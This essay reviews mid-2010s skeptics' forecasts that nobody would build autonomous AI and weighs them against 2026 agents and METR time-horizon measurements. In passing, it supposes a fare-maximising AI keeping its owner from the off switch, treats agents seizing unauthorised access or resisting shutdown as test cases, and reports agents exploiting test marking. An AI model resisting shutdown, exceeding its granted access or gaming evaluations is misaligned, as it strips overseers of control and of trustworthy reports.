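# Skeptics' forecasts that no one would build autonomous, goal-pursuing AI, and how they fared by 2026

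## What the skeptics forecast and what would count as a miss

After the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* (2014), a public dispute broke out in the mid-2010s over whether people could lose control of artificial intelligence. The book is about machines that are far better than people at reaching goals, and what happens if their makers choose the goals badly. In *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019), a published debate, the New York University philosopher David Chalmers retold the standard example of a highly capable machine that exists to make paperclips and gets rid of humanity, without malice, because people take up room where paperclips could go.

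Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and the physicist Stephen Hawking said it could end the human race. Several well-known scientists and philosophers replied that the machine they feared was not coming. Some thought nobody knew how to build it. Others thought that nobody would pay for it, that it would have no desire to rule, or that engineers would obviously build in safeguards. Enough time has passed to check these forecasts, as long as we are careful about what each person said.

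People also argued about dates, which tended to crowd out everything else. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to the skeptic Oren Etzioni, criticized him for attacking Bostrom's survey data on when human-level AI might arrive but not addressing the explanation that made Bostrom's book influential. Someone who thinks human-level AI is fifty years away can still expect software that pursues goals by itself next year.

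### Tools, agents and goals

*Tool AI* is a system that only returns answers or recommendations and leaves a person to decide whether to act on them. For example, a route planner lists three roads to the airport with a travel time for each, and the driver picks one or ignores them all.

A self-driving taxi given the same destination changes lanes, brakes for a cyclist and leaves the motorway when traffic stops. It is an *AI agent*, or autonomous AI, meaning a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. The ride is a *bounded task*, a goal with a clear end point, in this case when the passenger gets out.

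Suppose the owner of a taxi firm puts software in charge of the whole business, including setting prices, sending out cars and ordering new ones, and tells it to maximise fares. "Maximise fares" is the system's *objective*, the quantity or instruction that its makers train or tell it to satisfy. It is also an *open-ended goal*, one that is never finished, because the firm could always earn more. An open-ended goal does not by itself make something an agent. If the software only advised a human manager on tomorrow's prices, it would serve the same goal but still be a tool.

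In the taxi example, the worry arises because a firm that has shut down collects no fares. Keeping the owner away from the off switch would therefore help the software maximise fares, even though its instructions never mention a switch. Staying switched on would then be an *instrumental goal*, something a system pursues only because it helps reach another goal. A *dominance drive*, by contrast, is a built-in motive to gain power over others, such as some social animals have. A *safeguard* is any rule, training step, access limit or monitoring that people use to stop a system from doing harm while it pursues its goal, such as the off switch, a cap on prices or a dispatcher who watches the screens.

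The step from tool to agent can be small. Chalmers pointed out in the 2019 debate that Tesla's navigation software had long shown drivers a route and left the driving to them. Then the company added a button that let the car follow the route itself, though not yet on ordinary city streets.

### The speakers

Etzioni replied early, in December 2014. He was a computer scientist with more than twenty years in the field and ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen had formed the institute that year to pursue the benefits of AI and, according to Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, to counter fearful messages about it. In *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI*, Etzioni (2014) wrote that the trouble with the dystopian picture is that "it equates intelligence with autonomy". He argued that AI tools need a person to direct them, just as a calculator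 does not start making its own calculations. He granted that autonomous programs such as computer viruses existed, but said they were not intelligent. He considered IBM's Watson, which had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, clever in its narrow way but not autonomous. UW CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence*, a digest from the University of Washington's computer scientists, also includes his remark that the software of the day could not pass a science test for fourth-graders. A forum post headed *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us* noted that in 1994 he had co-written what became one of the most-read mainstream papers on AI safety.

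Andrew Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu. In February 2015 he said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, "I don't see any path for the software we write to turn evil." He compared working on the problem then to working on overpopulation on Mars, and said evil AI might come in hundreds or thousands of years, but he did not know. When the interviewer asked about sentient machines in forty years, Ng replied that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. The interviewer observed that he had not answered the question.

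The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker wrote *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (Pinker, 2015) in reply to the 2015 annual question of Edge, John Brockman's online forum for scientists and thinkers. He accepted that a machine could in principle exceed the human mind, but doubted that anyone would build one because "we will probably never see the sustained technological and economic motivation" to do so. The essay also makes the arguments about dominance and safeguards, so it appears under three claims in this report.

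In the same collection, the Tufts University philosopher Daniel Dennett treated the machine takeover as an urban legend and worried instead that people would hand authority to clueless machines (Dennett, 2015, *The Singularity*). He made his plainest forecast in a March 2017 interview with the Financial Times (Thornhill, 2017, *Philosopher Daniel Dennett on AI, robots and religion*). A blog post with a longer excerpt, *He Argues Humans Have Always Been Largely Robotic*, quotes him as saying, "All we're going to see in our own lifetimes are intelligent tools, not colleagues." Two years later, Dennett (2019) wrote in *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* that AI systems were not agents at all and that it was important to keep it that way, "which will take some doing".

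In September 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. Their central claim was that "intelligence per se does not generate the drive for domination", any more than horns do. They argued that animals evolved a survival instinct, but AI never went through natural selection and so doesn't need one. They added that even robot armies fighting a world war would remain under human command.

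### Four claims and how each could fail

Etzioni and Ng, and at times Dennett, held that *no technical path* led from the software of their time to intelligent machines that act for themselves. They were right if, in late 2026, the programs that act alone are still either simple, like a virus, or confined to games and simulations, and wrong if general-purpose agents complete varied real-world work that takes a skilled person hours. Researchers measure this by a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The verdict also depends on how such agents were developed. The skeptics overlooked a path if the agents grew out of methods already in use in the 2010s, such as *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries actions and training adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. If the agents needed a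 wholly new invention, much of Ng's remark about different algorithms still holds.

The claim of *no demand* comes mainly from Pinker and Dennett. In the 2019 debate, Dennett compared many imagined AI projects to a bridge across the Atlantic, which is possible but ruinously expensive and not worth having. The general claim fails if companies spend heavily, year after year, on systems whose selling point is that nobody has to approve the steps, and it holds if customers buy advice and still make the decisions themselves. Pinker's sentence needs a narrower test, because he was writing about a machine that duplicates and exceeds the human mind and took it for granted that a device to drive a car could pay for itself. A profitable robot taxi therefore doesn't count against his forecast. Sustained spending aimed at matching or beating people across the board would, even if the effort failed, because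 he forecast that there would be no motive to build such a machine. Chalmers told Dennett that he expected the opposite, since there would be incentives in finance, the military and science to take the human out of the loop, and autonomy would be "very hard to avoid".

Pinker, Zador and LeCun all argued that AI would have no drive for dominance unless somebody built one in. From the premise that being smart does not involve wanting to rule, they concluded that machines will not seek power by accident. The conclusion could be false even if the premise is true, for example if an agent disabled its own off switch in order to finish a job. A miss would therefore be an agent that gathers access it was not given, or resists shutdown, because that helps with an ordinary assignment. Such behaviour would not count if it appeared only when testers ordered it. A hit would be agents that are free to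 choose their means and leave the off switch alone.

The remaining claim is that *safeguards were certain*. Pinker found it bizarre to think roboticists would leave them out, given the common sense that already goes into table saws and space heaters. In the public comments under his own post of the 2019 article, LeCun said that one would have to be unbelievably stupid to give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. Taken literally, the forecast would be correct if developers installed any safeguard at all, but ineffective safeguards would offer no reassurance, so it should be judged both on whether developers built safeguards in and on whether they worked. LeCun expected some mistakes, as with early jetliners that lost their wings, so one accident that engineers then fixed would fit his forecast. It would be a miss if developers ran agents that they knew they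 could not contain, or if the same kind of failure kept recurring after each fix. Pinker also said that slow progress would leave plenty of time for feedback, which would be wrong if AI abilities advanced faster than developers could fix the problems.

Etzioni, to his credit, later wrote down tests of his own. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a critic's reply from 2020, reprints the article in which he listed the "canaries" whose collapse would warn of human-level AI:

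- a program that formulates its own learning problems
- cars that drive as well as people do
- an AI doctor that can handle the whole job and not only the scans
- a voice assistant that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic

Etzioni wrote that when a canary died, there would still be ample time to design off-switches. The critic answered that, by Etzioni's own account, the canaries die only when human-level AI is close, which is a bad time to start designing them. The list is valuable because a skeptic committed to it in advance, but it measures how close human-level AI is, which is not quite the same as whether anyone builds agents.

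### Descriptions, forecasts and advice

The skeptics described the AI systems of their day, forecast what would come later, and gave advice, and they switched among the three without saying so, sometimes within a minute. Only the forecasts can count as misses in 2026. A description of the systems of the day was true or false when it was made, whatever happened later, and advice that went unheeded is not a failed forecast.

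Dennett's remarks are hard to score as forecasts. In the March 2019 debate he said that turning Watson into an autonomous agent would take many person-centuries and that nobody yet knew how to do it, which describes the state of the field in 2019. He did make a forecast about conscious AI, saying "we're not going to see it", but that concerns consciousness rather than autonomy. He also advised keeping AI systems from being agents. If agents are everywhere in 2026, people ignored that advice, but this does not make it mistaken. His warning that it "will take some doing" suggests that he expected pressure to build agents. When Chalmers pressed him on market incentives, Dennett did not deny them, but said that if they led to genuinely autonomous AI, a very bad future would follow.

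LeCun is easy to misquote for a similar reason. In the 2019 comments he said that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous and that no good design existed for a machine that could work out new strategies in the real world. He also said he expected autonomous systems to need an objective with a trainable part, so that their handlers could teach them to behave. Quoting only the first two claims makes him seem to have denied that agents would ever exist, when he was already thinking about how to control them.

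The speakers also used "autonomy" in different senses. For Chalmers, a system is autonomous if it has a wide variety of goals and the power to achieve them. Dennett equated autonomy with free will. Etzioni (2017), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, counted even self-driving cars as tools, because "they don't decide where to go". By that standard a self-driving taxi is not autonomous, and neither is the software that runs the taxi firm, since the owner chose its goal. On this reading, hardly anything that could happen by 2026 would prove Etzioni wrong. It also does little to answer Bostrom, whose paperclip machine did not choose its goal either. It is fairest to score each remark in its author's own sense of the word, and then to ask separately whether the comfort he drew from it was justified.

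Deadlines also matter in judging these forecasts, and two have not yet passed. Etzioni thought "full" AI within twenty-five years was far less likely than an asteroid strike that wipes out humanity, and that period runs to 2039. Dennett's forecast covered "our own lifetimes". He died in April 2024 (Carter 2024, *Daniel Dennett's last interview*), but most of his readers are still alive, so that period has not ended either. He also required a colleague to be able to bear moral responsibility for a decision, and an agent could do a week's work unaided without meeting that standard.

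On these rules the main remarks sort as follows.

| Speaker | Date | Claim | Class | Testable reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etzioni | December 2014 | No technical path: AI tools need human direction, as calculators do | Description | Whether it was true of software in 2014 |
| Etzioni | December 2014 | No technical path: "full" AI within 25 years is less likely than a fatal asteroid strike | Forecast | Open until 2039; 2026 can show only how far developers have come |
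| Ng, in Splinter | February 2015 | No technical path from present software to machines that "turn evil" | Description, with a loose forecast of centuries | Systems built on the methods of 2015 do not do deliberate harm against their operators' wishes |
| Pinker | 2015 | No demand for a machine that exceeds the human mind | Forecast | Nobody keeps up large spending with that aim |
| Pinker | 2015 | No drive for dominance | Forecast | Capable systems do not seek power unless someone builds in the motive |
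| Pinker | 2015 | Safeguards certain | Forecast | Developers add safeguards at every stage and have time to correct them |
| Dennett, interviewed by Thornhill | March 2017 | Only tools, not colleagues, "in our own lifetimes" (he gave no single reason) | Forecast | AI systems remain things that people consult and can unplug, with no responsibility of their own |
| Dennett | February 2019 | People should keep AI systems from being agents | Advice | None; one can ask only whether people followed it |
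| Dennett, in Brockman | March 2019 | No technical path: nobody yet knows how to make Watson an agent | Description | Whether it was true in 2019 |
| Dennett, in Brockman | March 2019 | No demand for conscious AI | Forecast | Nobody builds a conscious machine; agents without consciousness do not bear on it |
| Zador and LeCun, in Scientific American | September 2019 | No drive for dominance without natural selection | Forecast | Agents do not seek power or resist shutdown on ordinary assignments |
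| Zador and LeCun, in Scientific American | September 2019 | Robots remain under human command, even in the worst case | Forecast | The people who deploy agents keep control of them |
| LeCun, in public comments | September 2019 | Safeguards certain: autonomous systems will have objectives that their handlers can train | Forecast | Developers can correct an agent's behaviour, and do so before mistakes become disasters |

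## The claim that no technical path led to autonomous AI

In 2015, Andrew Ng compared AI that turns against people to a future problem on Mars. Centuries from now, he told Splinter, people might have colonised Mars, and the planet might be crowded and polluted. Someone might then ask how he could not care about everyone dying there. His answer was that "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He thought nobody could plan usefully for a city on Mars before there was a way to get there, and that the same was true of hostile AI. Ng repeated the comparison in 2017, and Etzioni borrowed it for a lecture that year.

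Ng also had a technical reason. By 2015, programs that translate English into Chinese had trained on nearly all the text that exists in both languages, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people learn by a very different algorithm, so he thought human-level AI needed new algorithms.

Etzioni's objection was more about logic than timing. He wrote in *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* that the feared scenario assumes a smart computer "will create its own goals". In his 2017 lecture, he distinguished intelligence from autonomy, giving teenagers drinking on a Saturday night as an example of plenty of autonomy with little intelligence. His example of the reverse was AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, because it can choose only its next move and can't decide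 to play a different game. He called it "a fancy calculator" and said that his seven-year-old was more autonomous than any AI system.

*Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, traces the confusion to our experience with people. We expect trouble from released prisoners and unsupervised teenagers because they have desires that someone had been restraining, and we expect the same of machines.

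Etzioni's distinction between intelligence and autonomy is sound, but if the two are independent, a machine can have both, and nothing in his table rules out building one. To forecast that no one would, he also needed the claim that nobody knew how.

In public comments in September 2019, LeCun said that the AI systems of the time were not autonomous. Developers trained each system in advance, and it then carried out its task without any regard to the objective, so it could not depart from its original behaviour. Many programs did find new strategies in games and simple simulations, he said, but they learned far too inefficiently to be practical in the real world. He added that until somebody had "a hint of a beginning of a design", "we are arguing about the sex of angels", as quoted in The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019).

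The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that people can see that a badly chosen objective will cause trouble without knowing how a future system will achieve it. Four years earlier, commenters had discussed Ng's interview in a forum thread titled *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI). One argued that without knowing when such AI will arrive, nobody should be confident of having enough time to prepare. Both replies are reasonable, but neither contained a design or the visible path LeCun had asked for.

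### Why this was a fair description of 2015 to 2019

Etzioni's lecture described well how most AI then worked. People chose categories, such as cats and dogs, and labelled many examples by hand. An algorithm fitted a statistical model to those examples, and the model then predicted labels for new pictures. Etzioni called the algorithm's part "the last mile of learning" because people had done everything else. Spam filters and lane-keeping systems in cars worked the same way.

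Developers normally left a network unchanged after training, so a cat detector that mistook a fox for a cat would keep making that mistake. It had no goal to pursue and no actions to choose from, so it was accurate to call it a tool.

Reinforcement learning did produce systems that acted, which is why LeCun made an exception for games. A Go program can play against itself continuously, every game ends in a clear win or loss, and losing does almost no harm. A warehouse robot that needed a million one-minute attempts to learn to unpack a box would have to work for nearly two years without a break. It would drop many boxes in that time, and afterward it might still be unable to load a van.

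So LeCun's description was right for 2019. Etzioni had gone a little further, forecasting "more and more of this" for the following five or ten years, meaning more learning from examples that people had labelled. That method did spread, but the agents of the 2020s were built with a different one.

### From predicting text to taking actions

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text. They don't have to label the text, because each document already contains the right answer, which is the next word. A model trained this way on an enormous amount of text can continue a question with an answer, or the first half of a computer program with the second. Given a description of a job and a record of the work so far, it can also continue with a sensible next step, which is the ability that makes an agent possible.

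The rest is ordinary software. Engineers call it a scaffold, and in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* its job is to give the model tools and manage the loop:

1. The scaffold sends the model the goal, a list of the available tools and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. The model produces text that names a tool and what to do with it.
3. The scaffold runs the tool.
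4. The scaffold adds the result to the record and returns to step 1, until the model reports that it has finished or reaches a limit on time or text.

Suppose the owner of a small online shop types that Irish customers are paying the wrong tax and asks for a fix. On the first pass, the model writes a command to search the shop's files for the word "tax", and the scaffold runs it and gets back three file names. On the second pass, the model opens the file of tax rates, where the Irish rate looks out of date. On the third, it looks up the current rate, and on the fourth, it corrects the file and runs the shop's automatic tests. One test fails. On the fifth pass, the model's input includes the failure message, and the model searches for other places where the old rate appears. It finds a forgotten copy in the code that prints invoices, corrects that too, runs the tests again, and stops when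 they pass.

The owner approved none of these steps and may not have known that the second copy existed. No programmer had written a rule for what to do when the invoice test fails. The task is small and bounded, but the system that does it is an AI agent in the sense used here.

The network inside this agent still fits LeCun's description, since its developers trained it in advance and it doesn't change during the job. Only the text it receives changes, but that text includes the goal and the latest results on every pass, so the agent can change course when something unexpected happens. LeCun was right that the systems of his day ran unchanged after training, but wrong to conclude that such a system could not depart from a fixed course of behaviour. Etzioni's calculator comparison has a similar weakness, because a person still has to start the agent, but it can then take the remaining steps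 itself.

Models trained only to predict text made poor agents, which lost track of the task or repeated the same mistake. Developers improved them with reinforcement learning. For example, they give the model a broken program and tests that a correct repair would pass, have it attempt the repair many times, and adjust the network to make attempts like those that passed more likely.

This avoids much of the inefficiency that LeCun complained about. A model already trained on a great deal of text can repair some of the programs from the start, so there is success to reward, whereas the warehouse robot starts with random movements. Thousands of attempts can also run in parallel and be graded by a program. What the model learns from one repair often helps with the next.

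Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answers. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted both subjects, and answers in both are easy to check automatically. The analysis found no comparable speed-up on WeirdML V2, a test in which models have no outside tools, though it had only about a year of earlier results for comparison. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on models working without tools.

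### When the pieces came together

In mid-2020, less than a year after LeCun's comment, OpenAI opened its language model GPT-3 to outside programmers. Within weeks a hobbyist had connected it to a command line, the text window people use to run programs, and tried to make it work by itself. This experiment already had the basic design of an autonomous AI.

Auto-GPT, a free program that ran OpenAI's newer model, GPT-4, in a loop to pursue whatever goal the user typed in, followed in the spring of 2023. It drew a lot of attention and mostly failed. By then OpenAI was also letting its chatbot call outside services through plugins. The skeptics' case probably looked strongest at this point. Models could pass difficult exams but seemed to have very little ability to get anything done, and people in online debates pointed out that those who had warned about agents had not predicted this gap.

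The gap narrowed quickly. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Code and OpenAI released Codex, both commercial agents that write and fix software in the loop described above.

None of this needed a wholly new kind of machine. Reinforcement learning was decades old. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind these language models, in 2017, and OpenAI announced GPT-2, an ancestor of GPT-4, in February 2019. The start of the path was already public when LeCun said he could see no path, although hardly anyone at the time thought a text predictor could be the beginning of an agent.

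Ng has a better defence. He said that significantly different ideas were needed, and at least one important idea, the transformer, arrived two years later. But his translation example suggested that progress would come from programs that learned from less data, as people do. Developers mostly did the opposite and trained their models on far more text than the translation programs he described had used.

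### How long a task an agent can finish

A demonstration like the tax repair shows that agents exist, but not how much they can do. To measure that, Kwa and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks that took from about a second to 16 hours, then gave the same tasks to AI models.

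METR now uses over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them it hires skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Each agent gets six runs at each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent scored well by exploiting the marking instead of doing the work, and correct the score. METR then fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In its simplest form, the curve is

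P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, b sets how steeply success falls off, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the fraction is one half.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
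| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | added May 2026 | at least 16 hours | not reliable above 16 hours |

All rows except the last come from the table METR (2026) published in January. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. The correction hardly affects the comparison with GPT-4, the model Auto-GPT used. GPT-4 had a horizon of under four minutes, so it is unsurprising that Auto-GPT got stuck.

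An agent is expected to fail about half the time on tasks as long as its 50% horizon. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Anyone who wants to leave an agent alone would care more about a higher success rate, and at 80% the horizon is much shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reads METR's chart as giving Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about four hours. If its 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, then b in the formula would be 1, and the same curve would give it about a 94% chance of completing a one-hour task, or one failure in every 16 or 17 tasks.

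People also misread the hours, which measure a task's difficulty by how long a person would need, not how long the agent runs. The agent is usually several times faster. The person is also assumed to be new to the project, more like a freelancer on the first day than an employee who already knows it, and METR warns that such an employee would often need less time.

The evidence is weakest for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in its suite that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. By May 2026 the strongest models were failing so few tasks that METR added its warning about values above 16 hours. "At least 16 hours" therefore means that Mythos Preview had reached the limit of what the suite can measure, and its true value could be much higher.

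Even the measured growth rate depends on which tasks are in the suite. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. From 2024 onwards, the doubling time was 109 days on METR's old suite and 89 days on the enlarged one.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks, without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take people between about two and 30 minutes, he found that the longer ones were barely harder for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases, and part of the rise in time horizons from GPT-4 to the models of early 2025 is less impressive than it looks. This objection does not apply to the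 later rise from one hour to many, which matters most as evidence against the claim that no path existed.

### Work outside the tests

The tasks in the suite are tidy, with clear instructions and results that software can mark. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. The horizons grew exponentially there too, but from very different levels. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result and not just whether it passes the tests.

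METR's newest results, from November 2026, show the same split. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says the update included much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But METR's staff judged none of the AI evaluations that models designed to be useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has pressed for more creative tests of this kind, was not surprised.

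Estimates of how long a task the strongest models of late 2026 can handle vary widely. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated 30 to 40 hours from Anthropic's capability index. Naam used figures that Google and OpenAI had released on AI's performance in their own research work. He found that AI handled tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates in the style of METR's chart were 41 times higher than the Google figure and 33 times higher than the OpenAI one.

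Part of that difference comes from whose time is measured. An expert who knows the project may finish in a tenth of the time METR's newcomer needs, so the same job counts as much shorter. Naam thinks this doesn't explain the whole difference, and that tests favour clearly defined tasks because those are the ones a computer can mark.

He is probably right that the charts make the agents look better than they are. But he is disputing the forecast that agents will soon do months of work unaided, and his evidence comes from companies that already use them on real research. Agents need to work unaided for only hours, not months, to count against the skeptics' claim, and in software they can, though not dependably. The evidence is much weaker for work that calls for judgment. A 2019 forecast that agents would still be unreliable in 2026 would have been right, but the skeptics claimed that there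 was no visible way to build them at all.

### Ng on sentience and on timing

Ng tended to conflate AI becoming sentient with AI turning evil. In the 2015 interview he said that most people he talked to did not think the field was on a path to "sentience and consciousness", and shortly afterwards he gave his forecast of hundreds or thousands of years for AI that turns evil. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reported him as saying that there was "no clear path to how AI can become sentient", and this time the forecast of hundreds or thousands of years was for sentience.

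Time horizons don't test Ng's forecast about sentience, because an agent that finishes a 16-hour programming job would get the same score whether or not it felt anything. The tax example doesn't depend on whether the model has experiences either. On sentience, Ng's forecast is no less plausible in 2026 than it was when he made it.

Ng's use of the word "evil" weakened his argument about the timing of autonomous AI. A commenter in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* objected that "AIs don't turn evil". They depart from what their makers intended, and the commenter thought this was no further off than a self-driving car that hits a group of people while avoiding a dog. Such a failure requires a system that can act, but the system need not be conscious or malicious.

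Ng said he didn't know how long it would take, so it would be unfair to him to hold him to a date. But he gave its being far off as a reason not to work on the problem, and ten years later companies were selling general-purpose agents.

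## The claim that autonomy would not pay

Pinker doubted that anyone would have a lasting reason to build a machine with the whole range of human abilities, pointing out that the inventors of the car did not have to duplicate the horse. A device that drives a car or predicts an epidemic can pay for itself without being able to attract a mate or avoid rotten meat.

He was right about the appetites, but a machine without human appetites can still have the human range of abilities, and a customer might well want that range. The owner of a small shop would like one program that keeps the books, answers a supplier's letter and works out why the website is down. The comparison with the horse doesn't show whether anyone would pay for such a program.

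Dennett argued in his 2019 essay that people are better off with tools. He asked why anyone would want to turn Watson into a thinking, creative agent when the world already has more than enough natural conscious agents for any work that needs one. He also thought such a machine would be hard to hold responsible. He once asked his students at Tufts to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf, and the difficulty was how to punish the robot if it broke the contract. A person who breaks a promise can go to prison, but prison would barely inconvenience a machine, and dismantling it wouldn't kill it if someone had kept a copy of the software. Dennett wanted people who operate powerful AI systems to need a licence, as pharmacists and crane operators do, and a bond.

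Those are reasons to prefer tools, but they don't show that buyers will, and the opening of the same essay suggests that they may not. Dennett wrote that people give up something small for a new power and soon depend on it so much that "options become obligatory". A company whose competitors all use agents could have to use them too, whether or not it likes them.

### Karnofsky's case for tools

The fullest account of why tools might be enough predates all of these remarks. People kept asking GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to assess the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then GiveWell's co-executive director, explained why he would not recommend the institute. One of his objections was that it simply assumed advanced AI would be an agent.

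His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes for distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The software has no goal of getting the car anywhere, so tricking the driver would serve no purpose.

Karnofsky argued that a tool and an agent differ by a single instruction. Both first calculate which action would score best on some measure, given the data. The tool then displays that action, its likely consequences and the alternatives, whereas the agent carries the action out. As long as programmers can separate the calculation from this last step, they can always choose to display the answer. He believed they could do this in nearly all the software of the time, and that people should therefore picture advanced AI as a tool by default. He thought such a tool would be extraordinarily useful, and that people could inspect its reasoning without fear of being misled.

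He had less to say about incentives. Some people had told him that teams would build agents to gain power quickly and outrun their rivals. He did not deny that they might, but he called it shortsighted greed and said security measures should stop them. He also accepted that people could let a tool collect some data without asking once they had seen a particular step work as intended. That is sensible business practice, but an owner who keeps dropping approvals gradually turns a tool into an agent.

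### Gwern's reply

The best-known answer is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by the pseudonymous independent researcher Gwern. It argued that agents would beat tools in the market and would also be more intelligent. Gwern has since revised the essay, which now mentions GPT-3, so not all of it dates from 2016.

Gwern's commercial argument was that "autonomous agent AIs are what we and the free market want" and that everything else is a substitute. Someone searching for a family photograph wants that photograph and doesn't care how well the software sorts pictures in general. An investor would rather have the profit than excellent advice about a share that will be worth buying for only a few microseconds. Gwern also used Karnofsky's own example against him, arguing that people ask for directions only because they want to get somewhere, and most would be happy to get there without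 driving.

He also argued that an agent can do anything a tool can, since an agent that only reports its answers is a tool. The agent can therefore do as well as a tool by not acting when action wouldn't help, and it will do better when action would. Gwern called this a trivial proof, though he added that the system needs enough data to learn when not to act and must look far enough ahead to benefit from its experiments.

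Being able to act can also improve the answers themselves. A medical trial can often finish with a fraction of the patients if researchers may stop it as soon as the result is clear. Similarly, a program gives better answers if it can choose which examples to learn from, how long to work on a question and which database to consult. The coding agent that fixed the Irish tax rate found the forgotten copy of the old rate only because it could run the shop's tests and see one fail. If Gwern is right, a company whose AI can only give advice will sell worse advice than one whose AI can also act.

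### The cost of keeping a person in the loop

Gwern's remaining commercial point is that people are slow. He relied on Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much a whole job gains when they speed up part of it:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is the gain for the whole job.

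Suppose an insurance clerk spends an hour on each claim, half of it gathering documents and drafting a decision, and half checking the draft and signing it. Software that does the first half 20 times faster finishes it in 1.5 minutes, but the whole claim still takes 31.5 minutes, which is 1.9 times as fast as before. If the office also gives the software much of the checking, leaving the clerk six minutes of work, the software does the other 54 minutes' worth in 2.7 minutes. The claim then takes 8.7 minutes, which is 6.9 times as fast as the original hour.

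| Share of the work that software does | Gain if software is 20 times faster | Gain if software takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.9 times | 2 times |
| Nine tenths | 6.9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 16.8 times | 100 times |
| All of it | 20 times | No limit |

As long as the clerk does half the work, even infinitely fast software would raise the gain only from 1.9 to 2. Giving the clerk's half to the existing software would raise it to 20. The better the tools get, the more an employer gains by removing the person who uses them, and Gwern expected some employers to do this even where the AI was worse than the person in many other ways.

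His clearest case is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in each decision, faster software can at most double the firm's speed, and the firm will lose to competitors with no supervisor. But without a supervisor, nobody can step in quickly when something goes wrong. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour.

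Chess followed a similar course in tournaments where people played with computer help. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the players, who were no longer always grandmasters, mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By around 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

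### Errors, liability and checking

Trading and chess suit this argument unusually well. In trading, a delay of milliseconds can lose the deal. But an insurance customer can usually wait until tomorrow, and an office with too many claims can hire a second clerk to check twice as many a day. In a business like that, the main drawback of keeping a person in the loop is the wage rather than the delay, and the employer has to weigh that wage against the cost of mistakes.

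Checking is expensive too. If c is the cost of one attempt by an agent, v the cost of checking the result and q the chance that the attempt succeeds, the average cost of one good result is

(c + v) / q

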